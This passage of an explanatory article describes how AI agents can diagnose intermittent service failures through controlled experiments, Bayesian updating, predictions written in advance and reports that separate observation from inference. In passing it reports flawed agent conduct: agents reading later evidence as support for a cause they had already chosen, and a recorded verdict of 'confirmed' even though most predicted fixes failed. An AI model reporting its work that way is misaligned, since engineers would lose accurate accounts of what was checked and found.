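The search can go wrong if a test is also flaky for another reason, because the test may then fail by coincidence during a shuffled run. Ke and Marinov, in *Evaluating NONDEX for Modern Java Ecosystem*, therefore reran the suspect tests 50 times without shuffling and excluded those whose results varied. After a manual check, they had 1,001 tests in 56 projects that probably failed because of the shuffling. Fifty reruns are a useful control, though they can miss a flaky test that rarely fails.

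In a separate part of their study, covering 69 smaller projects, 109 of 626 flaky tests failed because of a single wrong assumption in Gradle, the program that builds those projects. An agent that looked only at the tests could have written 109 repairs without fixing the cause.

### Failing hardware and production load

Fault injection means deliberately adding a fault. Fariha and colleagues used it in their interventions to suppress suspected causes. SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, can overload a machine's processor, drop network packets, simulate damaged disk sectors or make file reads fail. An agent that suspects the shop's disk could make some reads fail on a test copy of the service and compare the errors with those in production. A match would show that a bad disk could cause the timeouts, but not that the production disk is bad.

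To test the real disk, engineers could move the service to another machine and run a harmless test program on the suspect one. If the read errors stay with the machine, the hardware is probably at fault, and if they follow the service, the software probably is.

A failure that occurs only under production traffic is also hard to reproduce in a test system. Engineers can instead apply a change to half of the servers and compare the two halves over the same period. Suppose the shop does this and the next five timeouts all occur on the unchanged servers. If the change had no effect, this would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), assuming that traffic is split evenly and the timeouts are independent. The comparison remains fair if the sale ends during the test, because traffic falls equally on both halves. If timeouts stop on both halves, something other than the change was probably responsible.

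### Three explanations for the shop's timeouts

Suppose the agent is considering three explanations for the timeouts: the service is losing database connections, a disk is failing, or Tuesday's release slowed the checkout code. The configuration shows that a clean-up job recovers lost connections every hour, which suggests an experiment.

The agent asks an engineer to stop sending customer traffic to one affected server, without changing its disk or software version. The agent then replays a recording of traffic ten times, starting each time with all fifty connections available. The recording contains many cancelled orders and ends in a burst of new ones. In five of the replays, chosen at random, the clean-up job stays off so that lost connections, the suspected cause, build up. In the other five, the job runs just before the burst to clear them.

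The agent sets out how it will classify the results. "Follows the clean-up" means timeouts in at least four of the five replays without the job and at most one of the five with it. "Neither" means timeouts in at most one replay of each kind. Anything else counts as "no clear difference". The table gives the agent's starting probabilities, invented for this example, and the likelihood of each result under each explanation.

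| Explanation | Starting probability | Follows the clean-up | No clear difference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connections | 35% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Failing disk | 15% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Tuesday's release slowed checkout | 35% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Something else | 15% | 10% | 35% | 55% |

If the release slowed the code, checkout should time out during the burst whether or not the job has run. A failing disk might cause no timeouts, because the replay may never read the damaged part.

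Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities. For lost connections, the starting probability times the chance of the first result is 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.32, so the updated probability of lost connections is 0.28 / 0.32, or about 88%.

| Explanation | If the result follows the clean-up | If there is no clear difference | If there are timeouts in neither |
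|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connections | 88% | 5% | 16% |
| Failing disk | 2% | 15% | 27% |
| Tuesday's release slowed checkout | 5% | 65% | 32% |
| Something else | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Either of the first two results would make one explanation clearly the most likely. The third would leave all four plausible, so the agent would need another experiment, perhaps one that tests the disk. It would learn much less by waiting for five more customer timeouts, since every explanation predicts them.

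Even the first result would not show which code loses the connections. It also would not show whether Tuesday's release introduced the loss, but repeating the replays on the previous version would.

### Writing the prediction first

The agent should write down its predictions and the rule for classifying the result before it runs the experiment, so that it can't adjust them later to protect its favourite theory. Suppose the replays produce no timeouts. An agent that suspects lost connections could say afterwards that the recording contained too few cancellations, while one that suspects the release could say that the burst was too small. Either might be right. But an agent that has already given this result a 15% chance under its theory, and a higher chance under the others, has to lower its confidence in the theory.

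Writing predictions first would address a weakness seen in SREGym, where agents tended to read later evidence as support for the cause they had already written down. The evidence that written predictions are useful comes from a different task, in which agents improve a coding agent's "harness" (its tools, instructions and memory). None of the studies below measured whether writing predictions first makes a diagnosis more accurate.

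Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had GPT-5.4 predict which of 89 programming tasks each set of changes would fix and which it might break. The agent could not alter the records or the program that checked the results. On average, 33.7% of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it predicted 51.4% of the fixes that occurred. Both figures were about five times those for random predictions. It was much worse at predicting damage. On average, 11.8% of the tasks it expected to break did break, and it predicted 11.1% of those that broke. These figures were about twice those for random predictions. If diagnosing agents have the same weakness, their forecasts of a workaround's side effects deserve less trust than their forecasts of its benefits.

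Vague scoring can undo the benefit of a written prediction. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) gives an example in which one predicted fix came true and four did not, yet the recorded verdict was "confirmed" because overall performance had improved. The equivalent at the shop would be to predict that timeouts will follow the clean-up job, observe fewer timeouts overall, and call the theory confirmed.

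The prediction should also include a sign that the experiment changed what it was meant to. *HarnessX* (2026) requires each proposed change to come with a "signature" that must appear in the activity record if the change took effect. For the shop, the signature would be a falling number of free connections while the clean-up job is off. If timeouts appear but that number stays at fifty, something else caused them.

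Written predictions also let a team check an agent's calibration sooner. The team may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, but it can learn the result of an experiment the same day. Comparing the predictions with these results shows whether the agent's forecasts are calibrated, although good forecasts of experiments don't guarantee good diagnoses.

### A report that separates observation from inference

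The report should let an engineer disagree with the conclusion without repeating the investigation. The table shows what the agent might write if timeouts appeared in all five replays without the clean-up job and in none of the replays with it.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed | About five timeouts a day since Tuesday. Timeouts in 5 of 5 replays without the clean-up job and 0 of 5 with it. Free connections fell to 3 with the job off. Each statement links to its query. |
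| Inferred | Lost connections 88%, slower checkout code 5%, failing disk 2%, something else 5%. |
| Evidence against the leading cause | The timeouts began on the day of the release, but no code that handles connections changed that day. |
| Checks not made | Which code loses the connections. Whether the previous version loses them too. The disk's health record. |
| What would change the ranking | A customer timeout while at least 20 connections are free. |
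| Workaround | Run the clean-up job every ten minutes. Expires on the 14th, before the next sale. |

Engineers who tried other diagnostic reports found a bare confidence value hard to interpret, which is a good reason to put the evidence beside it. The list of missing checks is useful because a reader who sees no mention of the disk may assume that the agent examined it and found nothing wrong.

"What would change the ranking" is what the team should watch for after the investigation ends. It should be something the team can measure, because an agent can explain away a general statement such as "new evidence about the database".

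The workaround needs an expiry date because it removes the timeouts that would otherwise remind people of the fault. On that date, somebody has to repair the leak or deliberately renew the workaround. The date should come before the next sale, the likely next trigger, because a large enough burst could use up the connections even with more frequent clean-ups.

### How Amazon's Kiro team reports a diagnosis

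Amazon's Kiro team already uses a similar format. In an August 2026 account, Somarouthu describes an alarm that went off when a model's responses were stopping partway through. Within fourteen minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step, linking every claim to the query behind it. The agent had ruled out the other explanations it considered, but it left the on-call engineer to choose between a production bug and a problem with scaling capacity.

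Leaving two causes open is better than picking one without evidence, though the diagnosis as described leaves out which was more likely. When a judgement is unclear, the team also asks models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. This is a sensible use of several models, because agreement between models proved little in the coding study.

In another case, the errors looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers, while the other groups had none. It suspected uneven quotas, and checking them exposed a bug in software that the service depends on. A well-chosen query can therefore distinguish between some causes without an experiment, especially when a fault affects only one part of a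 system.

The account is evidence of what one team does but not of how well it works, because Amazon sells Kiro and a fast diagnosis can still be wrong. The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, so it can't run an experiment like the shop's there without help. For an intermittent failure, it would have to ask an engineer to test some of the explanations it had "ruled out", because a normal reading taken between failures rules out very little.

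### Testing during an outage

A team needs much less evidence to act than to close the case. When customers can't check out, it can try a fix without waiting for ten replays if the chance of success justifies the harm a mistake could do. Closing the case requires good evidence that the fault is gone. Recovery alone should not count as such evidence, because agents in SREGym often restored service after a wrong diagnosis.

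Even during an outage, the agent has time to save the list of open connections before a restart and write one sentence predicting what the restart will do and by when. If some customers can still check out, engineers can roll back half of the servers first and compare them with the rest, which takes a few extra minutes.

The experiment can wait until service is back, with the workaround in place and the ticket still open. Some failures will never be worth the effort because they are rare, harmless or hard to reproduce. The team can close those tickets as "cause unknown" and leave the probabilities unchanged. The Kiro team's agent searches an archive of closed investigations at the start of each new one. In an archive like that, "cause unknown" is safer than a guess that later agents will read as a confirmed cause.
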